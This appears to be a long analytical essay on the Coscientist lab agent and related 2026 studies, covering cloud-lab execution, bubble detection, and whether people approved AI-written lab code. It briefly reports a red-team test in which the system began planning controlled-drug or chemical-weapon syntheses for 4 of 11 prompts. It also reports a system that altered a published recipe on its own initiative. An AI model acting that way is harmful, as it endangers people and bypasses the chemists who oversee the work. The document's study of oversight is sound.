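The lookup test left out much of the manual work of real experiments. It returned every yield immediately, so nobody had to dissolve reagents, carry a plate or read a chromatogram. With the set-up used for the palladium runs, 20 successive rounds of real experiments would have required 20 trips to the GC–MS instrument, and someone would have had to turn each chromatogram into a yield. Möller and colleagues did run physical experiments, in which their agent and a Bayesian optimiser raised the yield of a flow reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days.

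### Chemists against a language model

The University of Liverpool has also run a laboratory contest between a language model and chemists. In *Large language models do not replace chemists in a closed-loop catalysis experiment* (2026), Yeow, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and a human team try to improve the same catalyst, which uses light to produce hydrogen in a watery mixture. The same robots did the laboratory work for both. Each mixture could contain up to ten of 25 ingredients, including several light-absorbing semiconductors, a platinum salt and three surfactants (soap-like substances).

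This laboratory had automated much of what people did by hand in the palladium work. A mobile robot carried vials between stations that weighed powders, dispensed liquids, sealed the vials under nitrogen, shone light on them and measured the hydrogen by gas chromatography. Software sent the results back to the model, which proposed the next batch of 16 mixtures.

People still supplied the materials. They made four of the semiconductors themselves, in a synthesis that ended with 72 hours of stirring. They weighed and diluted the stock solutions and replaced them at least every four days. They also chose ten files of background material for the model to read. The model drew on the most relevant earlier study in all 20 trial starts with the files, but found it in only a quarter of the 20 starts without them.

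People also caught a measurement problem. In the early batches, the best mixtures made so much hydrogen that they overloaded the detector, producing a split peak in the chromatogram. The model received only the area under each peak, so it could not have detected this. The chemists shortened the light exposure from 60 minutes to 15 and explained the change to the model in a message. In the palladium work, too, only people seem to have looked at the chromatograms.

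The contest started after 23 batches planned by the model. The chemists then planned ten batches, and the model made two main attempts at the same ten, with differently worded instructions. Afterwards, Yeow and colleagues measured the best mixture from each attempt 15 times.

| Who planned the batches | Distinct mixtures tried | Hydrogen from the best mixture (micromoles per hour) | Standard deviation |
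|---|---|---|---|
| Chemists | 88 | 126 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1, first attempt | 75 | 117 | 17 |
| GPT-5.1, second attempt | 64 | 103 | 15 |

The chemists beat both of the model's attempts. Their lead over the first was 9 micromoles per hour, with a standard error of about 5, so chance could plausibly account for it. Their lead over the second was 23 micromoles per hour, which is too large to put down to chance. The chemists' mixture also gave the most consistent results. In a summary of the study, Möller and colleagues stress that the model concentrated on a narrow range of mixtures while the chemists explored more widely.

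GPT-5.1's mistakes are the most useful part of the study for understanding Coscientist. Before the first batch, the model calculated how much platinum a stock solution contained by treating the whole mass of the dissolved salt as platinum. Platinum makes up only about 40% of the salt, so the mixtures contained less of the metal than intended. Yeow and colleagues found the same error in most of the trial starts in which the model attempted the calculation, so it was not simply bad luck. The model later found that 1.25 millilitres of the platinum solution worked better than 0.5, but in batch 29 it went back to 0.5 without taking this result into account. It also once submitted a batch identical to the previous one.

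None of these mistakes stopped the robots. A wrong method name can keep a protocol from running, but a protocol with a wrong platinum calculation still runs and makes the wrong mixture. The Planner's calculations for the palladium reactions carried the same risk. Products formed, so its volumes were good enough for some of the starting materials to react. Without a yield, it is unclear whether the volumes were correct, and the main text does not say whether anyone checked them.

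Some failures needed immediate attention. In the model's second attempt, its data analysis failed in four of the ten batches, and a person restarted the batch each time. So even when a robot carried every vial, someone had to be available to keep the experiment going.

The study also offers some evidence that the model learned from its results, unlike the models that Gupta and colleagues tested. When Yeow and colleagues started it 20 times with no experimental data, only 2 of its 320 proposals used the combination of ingredients that later performed best in the early batches. When they restarted it 20 times with the results of 23 batches, 194 of 320 proposals used that combination, including at least one from every restart. GPT-5.1 is unlikely to have drawn this from general knowledge, because it would then have proposed the combination more often at the outset.

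The model's clearest advantage was speed. The chemists recorded 34.65 person-hours of reading, discussion and planning for their ten batches of 16 experiments, or about 13 minutes per experiment. (The caption to their time log gives the number of experiments as 320, but ten batches of 16 make 160, which Möller and colleagues also report.) Möller and colleagues put the model's total reasoning time at about one hour and say that the laboratory ran experiments twice as fast when the model planned them. The chemists' log covers only the time they spent deciding what to try, not the hours they spent making the semiconductors and preparing the stock solutions.

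## What was run at Emerald Cloud Lab, and who ran it?

The experiments described so far took place where their designers could reach the robot. The *Nature* article also reports a routine measurement of caffeine at Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL). Coscientist wrote the code, ECL's software set several of the conditions, and ECL's employees helped carry out the measurement.

The team ran the palladium reactions on an OT-2, not at Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL). Some logs in the preprint could suggest that syntheses were run at ECL. While planning how to make aspirin and aspartame, the Planner wrote that it would look for a procedure to perform the synthesis "in the cloud lab". Both logs, like the one for ibuprofen, stop at a DOCUMENTATION command. ECL was also an unlikely place for such reactions because it is mainly a life-science laboratory. In August 2026, its home page still listed organic and synthetic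 chemistry as "coming soon", although its *Instrumentation Catalog*, which carries a code suggesting December 2025, has a section on organic synthesis.

### Three separate investigations

ECL's Symbolic Lab Language (SLL) has a separate function for each type of experiment. In one test, the team checked whether Coscientist could choose suitable functions from a list of 114. A person described a task and the system replied with function names, so nobody had to handle a sample. The 16 functions for finding out what a mixture contains came from the preprint's version of this test.

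Code for a cloud laboratory also has to refer to materials by their names in the laboratory's database. ECL's database, for example, lists purified water as "Milli-Q water". Another investigation tested whether Coscientist could find stock items among 1,110 catalogue entries. This was also a search through a list, and nobody had to retrieve the items physically.

The team reports a physical run only from the investigation in which Coscientist wrote SLL code. Its code called the function ExperimentHPLC, and ECL carried out the experiment on a caffeine standard, a sample already known to contain caffeine.

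The three investigations were separate. A single run in which Coscientist picked a method, found the caffeine in the stockroom and ordered the measurement would have been a harder test, because a mistake at any stage could spoil the result. If each stage worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all three would work only 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

### How the measurement works

High-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC) separates the compounds in a liquid. A pump pushes solvent, called the mobile phase, through a column, a narrow tube packed with fine particles. The instrument injects a little of the sample into the solvent stream. Compounds that cling more strongly to the particles travel more slowly, so the compounds leave the column at different times. A detector at the end, often one that measures ultraviolet absorption, records each compound as a peak.

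Chemists describe how strongly a compound clings with the retention factor:

k = (t_R − t_0) / t_0

Here t_R is the time the compound takes to emerge, and t_0 is the time for a compound that does not cling at all. If these are 4 minutes and 1 minute, k is 3. A different column or solvent gives a different k. The instrument can also change the mixture of solvents during the run, which chemists call a gradient. For example, it might raise the share of one solvent from 10% to 90% over 30 minutes, so that even the compounds that cling most tightly come off.

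A run with a standard mainly tests the instrument and the method, since the chemist already knows what is in the sample. Laboratories do such runs routinely, and the chemistry here was easy. For Coscientist, the run tested whether it could write an order that ECL's system would accept and carry out.

### What Coscientist left to ECL's software

According to the *Nature* article, ECL's software set the column, mobile phases and gradients. These are the main choices in designing a separation.

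ECL's software can make these choices because customers can leave most of the function's options unset. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentHPLC*, a help page that was online in October 2025, a call needs only the function's name and the sample. Most of the other options default to "Automatic", and the software picks a column that suits the instrument and the type of separation. For a reversed-phase separation, in which water-repelling compounds cling most strongly to the column, it selects a water-based solvent and one based on acetonitrile. In an analytical run, it injects 10 microlitres or 90% of the available sample, whichever is less. The defaults may have been different in 2023, but the *Nature* article describes the same kind of arrangement.

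ECL's software set these conditions by applying general rules that people at ECL had written. Neither Coscientist nor a chemist chose them specifically for the caffeine. In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues had described a more ambitious plan, in which the web-search module would gather the options, instruments and parameters for an ECL function and the Planner would write them into the code. In the caffeine run, ECL's software did much of this work instead.

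The defaults were probably adequate, because caffeine is a small molecule that dissolves in water and absorbs ultraviolet light well. They may not work as well for a mixture, because two compounds that leave the column together appear as a single peak. A chemist would have to suspect this and change the conditions, since the code would be valid whether or not the compounds separated.

### The air bubble

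During the run, the instrument injected an air bubble along with the sample. In the *Nature* article, the team concludes from this fault that cloud laboratories need automated quality control.

An HPLC instrument picks up its sample with a needle, so it can draw in air if the vial holds too little liquid or the needle stops above the surface. Air that reaches the column can shift, distort or erase a peak, as Gusev, Kline and colleagues illustrate in *Machine learning anomaly detection of automated HPLC experiments in the cloud laboratory* (2025). A chemist can spot the damage when running a caffeine standard, because the expected result is known, but might mistake a missing peak in an unknown sample for a real result.

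Correct code could not have prevented this. Gusev and colleagues point out that a scientist in an ordinary laboratory often has to stay near the instrument to watch for bubbles, leaks and empty solvent bottles. That person could stop the run, refill the vial and inject again. A cloud laboratory customer works remotely and may learn of the problem only when the data arrive.

| Step | Who or what did it | Basis |
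|---|---|---|
| Decide to measure a caffeine standard | People, by inference | The team designed the test |
| Write the ExperimentHPLC call | Coscientist | The *Nature* article |
| Submit the call to ECL | Unassigned | A person or software could do this |
| Set the column, mobile phases and gradients | ECL's software | The *Nature* article |
| Prepare and load the sample and solvents | ECL staff, by inference | People did the steps that ECL had not automated |
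| Inject the sample and measure it | HPLC instrument | The type of experiment |
| Notice the air bubble | People, by inference | The team describes it in the article |

The missing name beside the submission also leaves open whether anyone approved the call before it ran.

### The people from ECL

In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues thank the ECL team, especially Ben Kline, Ben Smith and Brian Frezza, for help with "parsing their documentation". The *Nature* article also thanks ECL employees by name for help with "executing experiments". By then, Kline had become an author. His contribution was to analyse the documentation module so that it could produce SLL code.

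The article's broader acknowledgements fit its broader scope. The main text of the preprint reports no run at ECL. However, the team promised in the preprint's data statement to release data on "cloud lab execution" later, so by April 2023 they had either run something there or expected to.

Kline's work was part of setting up the task. Getting help from the company that invented the language is a sensible way to connect a model to unfamiliar equipment, but it makes the caffeine run weak evidence of how Coscientist would manage at a laboratory whose staff had not helped prepare it.

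"Executing experiments" is about as vague as saying that Boiko "assisted" with the experiments, and could mean submitting the code, correcting it, loading a vial or repairing a pump. The jobs of the people thanked don't show which it was. Smith and Hou's *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS* lists Smith as vice-president of engineering, which fits helping with documentation but doesn't rule out helping with a run.

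Boiko and colleagues declared in the preprint that they had no competing interests "at this moment". None of the three authors worked for ECL. Kline, who was added as an author in the later version, had a competing interest because his employer sells access to the laboratory where the caffeine run took place. ECL has since used the work to promote itself, listing the *Nature* article in its catalogue under a heading about "seamless integration" with artificial intelligence. However, the article mentions the air bubble and criticises cloud laboratories for it, which a company writing an advertisement would probably have avoided.

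### How ECL handles an order

ECL's help pages and catalogue describe what happens between an order and its result. The dated copies are from October 2025 to August 2026, so the details may not apply to the caffeine run. The broad outline goes back to at least 2021, when an interviewee in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Cloud lab solution empowers access of research tech from miles away* divided the process into four steps, beginning with "Command, Run, Explore". ECL's catalogue uses the same names for the steps.

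Customers can first have the software check their code. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Validating Experiments* lists checking functions for many types of experiment. The one for HPLC tests whether the samples and options are valid and returns true or false. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentHPLCQ* shows a call that fails because of a buffer in its gradient options. (Both pages are undated.) Such a check can find a fault in an order, but it cannot determine whether the experiment is worth doing or whether the needle will draw in air.

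According to Emerald Cloud Lab's guide *Experiment Tracking And Management*, online in April 2026, a new protocol stays in a cart until the command ConfirmProtocol sends it to the laboratory. Other commands return it to the cart or cancel it permanently. Each account has a set number of "lab threads", the maximum number of experiments it can run at once. If all of them are in use, the protocol waits in a backlog before it joins the queue for instruments.

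Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL) promises in its catalogue that experiments start within 24 hours of submission. It says results take "just hours" in one passage and "just a few days" in another. It also says customers can write scripts that run whole series of experiments automatically, so a language model connected to such a script might order an experiment without anyone clicking a button. However, the catalogue describes what ECL offered in late 2025 and doesn't show how the caffeine order was submitted.

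ECL also keeps a detailed record of each run. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol, HPLC]*, which was online in May 2026, an HPLC record includes the investigator who created the protocol, the site, and the dates on which the protocol was confirmed, queued, started and finished. It also includes photographs of the solvents from just before the run and, if a technical problem stopped the protocol, a link to its replacement. If ECL kept similar records in 2023, the one for the caffeine run could fill several gaps in the published account.

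### What the operators do

Emerald Cloud Lab's staff do the physical work of experiments for its customers, although the company's catalogue tells customers that experiments run with "no physical labor involved". In January 2026, the company advertised for people to run protocols at its site in Austin, Texas (Emerald Cloud Lab, *Laboratory Operator I, II, & III*, 2026). The operators follow detailed written instructions with little supervision, handle small parts and lift materials. They work 12.5-hour shifts, by day or night, and earn $20 to $26 an hour.

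On its home page, Emerald Cloud Lab offers "both automated and manual techniques". The manual ones include making stock solutions and handling solids, both of which people also had to do for the palladium work, but the company says its system allows these techniques "to be reliably automated and scripted". Together with the job advertisement, this suggests that ECL sometimes calls work automated when software gives the instructions and a person follows them. Such a run is not unattended, though this may not matter to a customer who only wants the data.

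Emerald Cloud Lab's steps for an HPLC experiment include installing the column and later removing it and putting it away. The record format also has an entry for a syringe that pulls air and solvent out of the tubing to clear bubbles. Operators probably do these jobs, but the instrument does the long middle part, injecting the samples one after another and measuring them.

Other employees are available to step in when something goes wrong, though they may do nothing during a smooth run. Emerald Cloud Lab advertises an on-site team of scientists who deal with instrument problems, and customers can send questions about unexpected behaviour to a diagnostics team.

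The best evidence of who staffed ECL around the time of the caffeine run comes from The Guardian, which visited in September 2022. It reported that ECL had first hired scientists and laboratory technicians to keep the site running, but the work left them little room for creativity. By the time of the visit, most of the people on the floor were former Amazon employees, and Frezza told the newspaper that ECL paid them twice what Amazon had. The person who handled the caffeine was therefore probably following instructions and making few experimental decisions.

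### Detecting bubbles automatically

In October 2025, Gusev and colleagues described a system at ECL that does part of the quality control the *Nature* article had called for. Two of the seven were at Carnegie Mellon University. The other five, including Kline, Smith and Frezza, declared that they worked for ECL and its sister company, Emerald Therapeutics.

The system checks an instrument's pump pressure for signs of air bubbles. Air compresses far more easily than liquid, so a bubble in the tubing makes the pressure fluctuate in a recognisable way. An experienced chemist can see this in a plot of pressure against time. The researchers wanted a model to do the same for every run, on instruments from different manufacturers.

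The researchers began with 25,423 HPLC experiments, too many for an expert to label one by one, so they used active learning, in which a model selects the runs for the expert to check. In a first subset, an expert found 93 runs with bubbles. The researchers trained a model on these and on a random selection of other runs, which they assumed were normal because bubbles seemed rare. The model then searched the whole collection and picked 500 traces for the expert, 287 that probably had bubbles and 213 that it could not classify confidently. After one more round, the researchers had 700 confirmed cases.

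The final model was a one-dimensional convolutional neural network, which passes small filters along the pressure trace to find patterns. Its training data had ten normal traces for every trace with bubbles. The expert had labelled 261 of the 7,000 normal traces, and an earlier version of the model had classified the rest as very unlikely to contain bubbles. The finished model works without a person, but its training depended on the expert's judgement.

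To test it, Gusev and colleagues had an expert label 967 later runs at ECL. The model agreed with the expert on 96% of them, and its F1 score was 0.92. The formula for this score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of traces with bubbles that the model found, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of traces with bubbles that it missed. The score is useful when one result is much more common than the other. A model that never reported a bubble could have a high accuracy if bubbles were rare, but its F1 score would be 0.

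The two results also give a rough idea of how common bubbles were. An accuracy of 96% means about 39 mistakes in 967 traces. With 39 mistakes, an F1 score of 0.92 requires about 224 correct detections, so roughly a quarter of the runs in the test had bubbles. The researchers had expected about 1%, and they acknowledge that the actual frequency was higher. They add that more than 90% of the time, bubbles in the lines are temporary and don't appreciably affect the results measured in ECL's routine instrument tests. Even so, these figures make the caffeine run's trouble with air look less unusual.

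The model also helped find a faulty machine. Among eight instruments with at least 100 runs each, one had unusually high bubble scores. The cause was malfunctioning check valves, which are supposed to stop liquid from flowing backwards, and the scores fell after the valves were replaced. ECL's routine tests take place only weekly or monthly and can miss faults that come and go.

It is doubtful that the model would have caught the bubble in Coscientist's run. Gusev and colleagues focus on air in the lines that carry solvent to the column, which they attribute mainly to poorly degassed solvents, temperature changes, leaks and air left behind after a change of solvent. They do not list air drawn up with a sample, which enters the flow after the pump, at the start of the run. The model excludes the first part of each pressure trace, because the pressure is often unstable then and would cause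 false alarms. It could therefore discard the part in which an injected bubble is most likely to show up. The researchers do not report a test of this case.

ECL's software applies the model after the data have reached the database, so it does not save a spoiled run. It stores the estimated likelihood of a bubble with the results. Gusev and colleagues propose automatic repeats as a future development. In the version they describe, a customer with a bad chromatogram would get a warning but still have to order the experiment again.

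## Did anyone approve the generated code before it ran?

Coscientist wrote calculations in Python, protocols for the OT-2, and SLL orders for ECL. The calculations almost certainly ran without anyone's approval, because the team built the system to run them that way. In the preprint and the main text of the *Nature* article, the team describes code for the OT-2 and ECL going to the laboratory but doesn't mention anyone approving it line by line.

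### Calculations in a container

When the Planner issued a PYTHON command, a module ran the code in a Docker container. The container is a closed-off software environment with its own files, which makes it harder for faulty code to damage the rest of the computer. Boiko and colleagues write that this module contains no language model and "simply executes the code".

The Planner corrected its own code after error messages, sometimes more than once. In *Breaking Boundaries*, a podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Gomes says he found this funny to watch. Asking a person to approve each attempt would have slowed the work and gained little, because the container already limited the damage faulty code could do.

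However, the container protects the computer but does not catch mistakes in the chemistry. When planning a synthesis of aspartame, the Planner calculated that it needed 45.2 mg of aspartic acid and 56.1 mg of phenylalanine. The program ran without an error, but Boiko and colleagues note that the planned product lacks a methyl group, so it would not have been aspartame. The web-search module had even given the Planner the information that aspartame is a methyl ester. This plan never reached a laboratory, but the container would not have stopped the wrong recipe from getting there, because the program's output was an ordinary pair of numbers.

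### Protocols for the OT-2

Code for the OT-2 went to a module called "Automation", which passed it to the robot. Boiko and colleagues mention no approval at this step. In the log of the dye test, a message that the data are ready comes directly after the Planner's program.

The lack of any mention of a review is weak evidence that nobody read the code. The logs contain only messages to and from the Planner, so they would look the same if a chemist had read the code before starting the robot. Chemists also seldom mention in a paper that they read a program before running it. Some of the programs were short, and someone who knows Python could read the dye protocol in a few minutes.

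People looked at some of the code. Boiko and colleagues call the drawing protocols "mostly accurate" before describing what the robot did with them, so somebody seems to have compared the programs with the requests, though perhaps only afterwards. In the interview, Gomes recalls that some of GPT-4's early programs for the OT-2 failed because Opentrons had updated its software, and that he could see what needed fixing. But this was debugging after a failure during development, rather than approval before a run.

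Gomes also says that the team originally wanted autonomy, where a person would set the task and the system would carry it out. The preprint similarly describes a Planner that needs no further clarification if the request is detailed enough. A system designed this way can continue without anyone's approval, but a cautious researcher can still read its code.

The main evidence of human control is the statement in both papers that Boiko "assisted and oversaw" the experiments. He was well qualified to check the code because he had built the Planner and the module that ran the calculations and, according to Gomes, had done a master's in organic chemistry. But "oversaw" could mean that he watched the experiments, was able to stop them, or approved their code, and these offer different protection.

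Someone watching an OT-2 can see that a plate is crooked or that the pipette has failed to pick up a tip. To prevent harm, they also need to be able to stop the robot in time. Watching does little to catch a mistake that looks normal. If the robot had taken the wrong one of the two bases in the palladium work, an observer would have seen the pipette draw liquid from a well, exactly as in a correct run. Someone who checked the code against a map of the plate could have found the mistake before any liquid moved.

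"Oversaw" suggests that Boiko watched the runs and could probably have stopped them. It doesn't show that he approved the code.

### The wrong name for the heater–shaker

The mistake in the palladium protocol is the best test of these possibilities. The Planner's first version used a wrong name for the heater–shaker. The preprint describes it as a module name, which identifies the device on the deck, while the *Nature* article describes it as a method name, which is a command for the device, such as to heat or shake.

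Boiko and colleagues write that the model noticed the mistake and corrected it, but they do not explain how it noticed. Python normally accepts an unknown name when it first reads a program. If a command is "start_heating" in the manual but "begin_heating" in the program, the error appears only when Python reaches that line and cannot find the command. So either some software ran the program, or someone or something compared the name with the manual.

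A simulation could have exposed the mistake by running the protocol on a software stand-in for the robot, so that nothing moved. The robot's software could also have analysed the protocol automatically on upload. In either case, the Planner would have received an error message before the robot used any reagents.

The protocol could instead have failed on the robot. A wrong module name would probably have stopped it near the start, because a protocol normally lists its equipment before it moves any liquid. A wrong method name might have stopped it much later, when the target plate already contained reagents. Somebody would then have had to clear the deck and put in a new plate and new tips before running the corrected version.

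The least likely explanation is that a person spotted the wrong name and told the Planner. Boiko and colleagues praise the system's ability to correct its code from "automatically generated outputs", and they add the missing software package to the "already mentioned examples". The heater–shaker fix is the only code correction they describe earlier in the main text. They also write that errors from the Automation module return to the Planner in the same way as errors from the container. Software therefore probably produced the message that exposed the mistake.

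How independent the correction was depends on whether the error appeared in a simulation or during a run on the robot. After a simulation, the Planner could have fixed the protocol without human help. If the run had failed halfway through, the Planner would have fixed the code, but a person would have had to reset the robot. The preprint's appendix on the palladium experiments contains only the GC–MS results, not the messages that came between the two versions of the protocol.

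Stoughton writes that the system "nailed it on the first try". If he means that the first attempt on the robot succeeded, the mistake must have been found earlier, in a simulation or an analysis. But he may mean only that the first completed reactions gave the right products.

An expert who had checked every line of the first version against the manual would have found the wrong name. Either nobody read that version before software tested the protocol, or a reader missed the error, which would have been easy because the module was only about six months old. It is still unknown whether anyone read the corrected version, the one that handled the chemicals.

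### Orders for Emerald Cloud Lab

The team doesn't say in the main text whether a person, or a program such as ECL's checking functions, examined the caffeine order before it ran. In the interview, Gomes says ECL has its own safety checks but calls them "definitely not enough". He also discloses that he is ECL's AI scientific expert, so he was in a position to know about the checks and had no obvious motive to belittle them.

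In the interview, Gomes says that ECL has its own safety checks but calls them "definitely not enough". He discloses that he is ECL's AI scientific expert, so he had reason to know about the checks and no obvious motive to understate their value.

A human reader may do little to catch invalid code. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, tested GPT-4 before its release and asked it to write code for ECL. It responded in a made-up language with realistic syntax. Labenz had studied chemistry, and the chemistry looked right to him, but he could not tell whether the code was real and found no documentation to compare it with. A program that checked the code against the valid commands could have rejected it at once.

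ECL's employees knew the language, so Kline or one of his colleagues could have competently checked the caffeine order if they read it before it ran. The article's thanks for help with "executing experiments" could cover such a check. But ECL's software set the column, solvents and gradients, so to approve the experiment properly, they would have had to look at these settings as well as the code that Coscientist wrote.

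### What the team recommended

In the preprint, Boiko and colleagues recommend that a person review and approve "potentially sensitive experiments", especially those with harmful substances or methods. They also want specialists to oversee the system's physical actions more generally. The palladium reactions were well known, and the team probably did not regard them as sensitive. The researchers could have followed their own advice while letting the robot run unapproved code under Boiko's supervision.

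A safety test showed that a laboratory could not rely on the system to refuse dangerous requests, which helps explain why the researchers wanted human approval. They gave it 11 prompts asking for controlled drugs or chemical weapons, but did not make any of the substances. In four cases, the system produced a plan and tried to look up how to carry it out. It refused the other seven, but five of those only after searching the web.

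The researchers also consider fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines simply connected for remote use, because the major cloud laboratories screen and monitor experiments. These checks mainly protect against misuse. Screening for dangerous chemicals would not have flagged the caffeine order, although that run went wrong.

Gomes sounded more relaxed when the *Nature* article came out. Chemistry World's *First GPT-4-powered AI lab assistant independently directs key organic reactions* quotes him as saying that Coscientist plans experiments for the hardware it has, executes them and analyses the results. He also told the magazine, "Absolutely nothing prevents you from running Coscientist fully autonomously."

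Gomes limited his reassurance to things that people have done hundreds of times, and the article also reports the team's advice to keep a human in the loop for new tasks with unknown risks, so his remark doesn't seem to reject human approval in general. It suggests that the software did not require approval. Because the remark is about what users could do, it doesn't show that nobody approved the code for the published experiments.

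His distinction between familiar and new tasks makes sense for chemical hazards but less sense for code. Chemists have run Suzuki couplings many times, but the Planner wrote a new program for this one, and the program contained a mistake. A familiar reaction can still go wrong if the robot adds ten times too much of an ingredient.

Approval also becomes harder as the number of experiments grows. Gomes told Chemistry World that Coscientist had run more than 1,000 reactions the previous weekend, or about one every three minutes over 48 hours. A chemist might be able to read one program that fills a plate, but could hardly review every reaction separately. Two systems published in 2026 show how much of this checking can be automated.

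### Simulating the run

*Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation* (Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin, 2026) describes a system from the University of Glasgow that turns published recipes into instructions for robots. The system writes these instructions in XDL, a language for describing chemical procedures, and checks them in three stages.

A parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, first looks for faulty syntax, badly defined units, and missing equipment or reagents. A language model then compares the instructions with the original recipe to find steps that are missing or in the wrong order. Finally, the software simulates running the procedure on either an OT-2 or a Chemputer, the Glasgow group's own synthesis robot, to find problems such as a temperature or stirring speed outside the machine's range. After each failed check, the software sends the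 errors back to the model that wrote the instructions, which can try up to six times.

Pagel and colleagues tested the process on 150 procedures. The parser accepted 149 of them (99.33%), but only 142 (94.67%) passed all three checks. Checking only the syntax would therefore have accepted seven procedures that failed a later check. In a smaller test, the translations became less accurate when the researchers removed the comparison with the recipe.

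The researchers warn that a procedure can pass the checks and still be incomplete or inaccurate. In their example, a procedure passed although its temperature was too high for refluxing a methanol solution (boiling it while the vapour condenses and runs back). Methanol boils at about 65 °C, and a robot may be able to heat well beyond that. The system had produced this procedure without its usual databases of chemical information and earlier procedures.

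In another case, the system changed a published recipe on its own initiative, reducing 30 extractions with ethyl acetate to three because 30 looked like a misprint. The robot ran the procedure, but none of the starting material reacted. A chemist then had to repeat the synthesis, following the published version closely, to check that the change had not caused the failure. The reaction still did not work, so the system may well have been right about the misprint. But reducing 30 extractions to three is an experimental decision, and a chemist could have considered it if asked to approve the procedure before the robot ran it.

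The same kinds of check would catch some mistakes in a protocol like Coscientist's and miss others.

| Mistake | What could find it before the run | What could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A command that does not exist | A simulation, or a reader who knows the manual | A check of Python's grammar |
| Heating to 120 °C on a module that reaches 95 °C | A simulation with the module's limits | A check of Python's grammar |
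| A missing heating step | A comparison with the request or recipe | A simulation |
| Taking the wrong base from an existing well | A comparison of the code with the plate map and the plan | A simulation |
| A well that somebody filled with the wrong solution | An inspection or test of the plate | Any check of the code alone |

Taking the wrong base is the most worrying mistake the code can contain, because every command is still valid. The well exists, the pipette can hold the volume and the robot can reach the target plate. Both a simulation and the robot would report a successful transfer. Only a person or program that knows which base the experiment needs could recognise the mistake.

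### Asking the model to check itself

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that relies more on language models to check their own work. The system prepares experiments for the Big Kahuna, a large liquid-handling robot. Unlike Coscientist's original design, it asks the user to confirm unclear details, such as a solution's concentration, and a person verifies the procedure before the robot runs it.

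In this system, the language model writes a list of steps in a fixed format, and a conventional program, rather than the model, translates them into a file for the machine. A wrong heater–shaker name would therefore be unlikely. The researchers found that this translation was perfectly accurate. The steps themselves can still contain mistakes, so the system checks them first.

The model can check the procedure in two ways. In a guided check, it goes through seven questions, such as whether the units are right and whether each heating step lasts long enough. In an unguided check, it receives the whole conversation and the finished procedure, looks for any mistake, and can revise the steps up to five times.

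Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times. They compared the steps with procedures written by experts and also measured errors in the amounts of chemicals with the normalised root-mean-square error:

nRMSE = √(mean of (generated amount − correct amount)²) / (largest correct amount − smallest correct amount)

A score of 0 means every vial would receive the right amounts. The version with the most accurate amounts, which used guided checks, scored about 0.03, so its typical error was about 3% of the range of correct amounts.

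Guided checks made the list of steps more accurate. Unguided checks worked better for amounts, reducing the error by 37% in the simplest version and by more than half in the others, but they made the model split the addition of water into unnecessary steps. Part of the improvement in amounts probably came from a stronger model, because the unguided checks always used a reasoning model, even when the model that wrote the procedure was not one.

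One test experiment shows the kind of mistake these checks need to catch. The user wanted samples with different concentrations of ethylene carbonate, which the robot would add as a 1% solution. Models without reasoning training treated the solution as pure ethylene carbonate. A 500-microlitre sample at 0.2% needs 1 microlitre of the pure substance, or 100 microlitres of the solution. A valid command to dispense 1 microlitre of the solution would therefore add only a hundredth of the ethylene carbonate needed.

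The system has few hard limits on what the model can write. Panapitiya and colleagues explain that it relies on written instructions to keep the model within the robot's limits and has no formal program to enforce them, so it cannot guarantee compliance. They therefore call the final human verification critical.

Human reviewers made mistakes too. The researchers had a systems engineer who knew the Big Kahuna well go through all five experiments with the system and correct any errors. The engineer improved most of the procedures but missed that one lacked essential stirring commands, another assigned stirring and capping to the wrong plates, and a third set the stirring speed to zero. The researchers suggest that such details are easy to miss when an expert is concentrating on the chemicals. This was only one person, but the engineer had been told to look for mistakes, which may be more than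 Boiko was doing when he oversaw Coscientist.

Three data scientists and software engineers also used the system, with instructions to answer its questions but not to correct it. On the simple and moderately difficult experiments, their procedures were less accurate than those the system produced when told to use its best judgement. Their answers were sometimes unclear and may have misled the model.

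The robot's software accepted all five procedures from the engineer's sessions, including the three with stirring mistakes that the engineer had overlooked. The researchers also ran all five experiments in a simulation mode, in which the robot's arms do not move, and reported no failures. They then ran the two simplest experiments on the robot itself, and neither of these had an overlooked stirring mistake.

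## Does the paper's account of its autonomy match the recorded procedure?

The *Nature* article has no "Methods" section, where chemists would normally look to find out who did what. A reader has to piece the procedure together from the main text, the extended data (extra material published with the article), the statement of each author's contributions and the acknowledgements. The team refers readers to the supplementary information for further detail. The abstract leaves out the manual movement of plates, which is described in the main text, Boiko's supervision, which is listed in the contributions, and the help from ECL's employees, which is noted in the acknowledgements.

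The team describes Coscientist's autonomy in four main phrases, each accurate on one reading and inaccurate on another. They write that the system "autonomously designs, plans and performs" complex experiments, and they call its work "(semi-)autonomous". They also state that "no human decision-making was involved" in the palladium run and list "successful reaction optimization" among the system's achievements.

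### Designing, planning and performing

The dye test and the palladium work are strong evidence that Coscientist designed and planned experiments. Stoughton reports that it took less than four minutes to design the coupling procedure. People had narrowed the problem beforehand, but a student given a tray of ready-made solutions and asked for a Suzuki coupling would still have to design a procedure.

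Whether Coscientist "performs" experiments depends on how much of an experiment the word covers. Chemists often say they performed an experiment when a technician or a shared facility did part of it, and a chemist who programs an OT-2 might well say she performed the transfers that the robot carried out. By that standard, Coscientist performed the mixing, heating and shaking. Boiko and colleagues use the word this way in the preprint, where a caption describes the couplings as "designed and performed by the Agent".

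The word "autonomously" makes the paper's claim much stronger. If the word applies to the whole experiment, the claim is false for the palladium work, because people moved the plates and the chemical analysis took place outside the system.

The phrase is also more general than the evidence. Of the six tasks that Duffy lists in the university's announcement, only three led to a physical run. The others were planning syntheses of known compounds, navigating equipment manuals and optimising reactions from existing data. In the synthesis test, the team scored procedures written by several language models on how detailed they were and whether they would have produced the right substance. Stoughton reports that only GPT-4 with web search wrote an acceptable procedure for ibuprofen. That result is good evidence of planning, but the team could score the procedure without carrying it out.

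### The brackets in "(semi-)autonomous"

The term "(semi-)autonomous" can be read as either "autonomous" or "semi-autonomous", which suits the experiments as a group. The Planner's calculations ran and returned their errors without human help, but people had to handle plates for the couplings.

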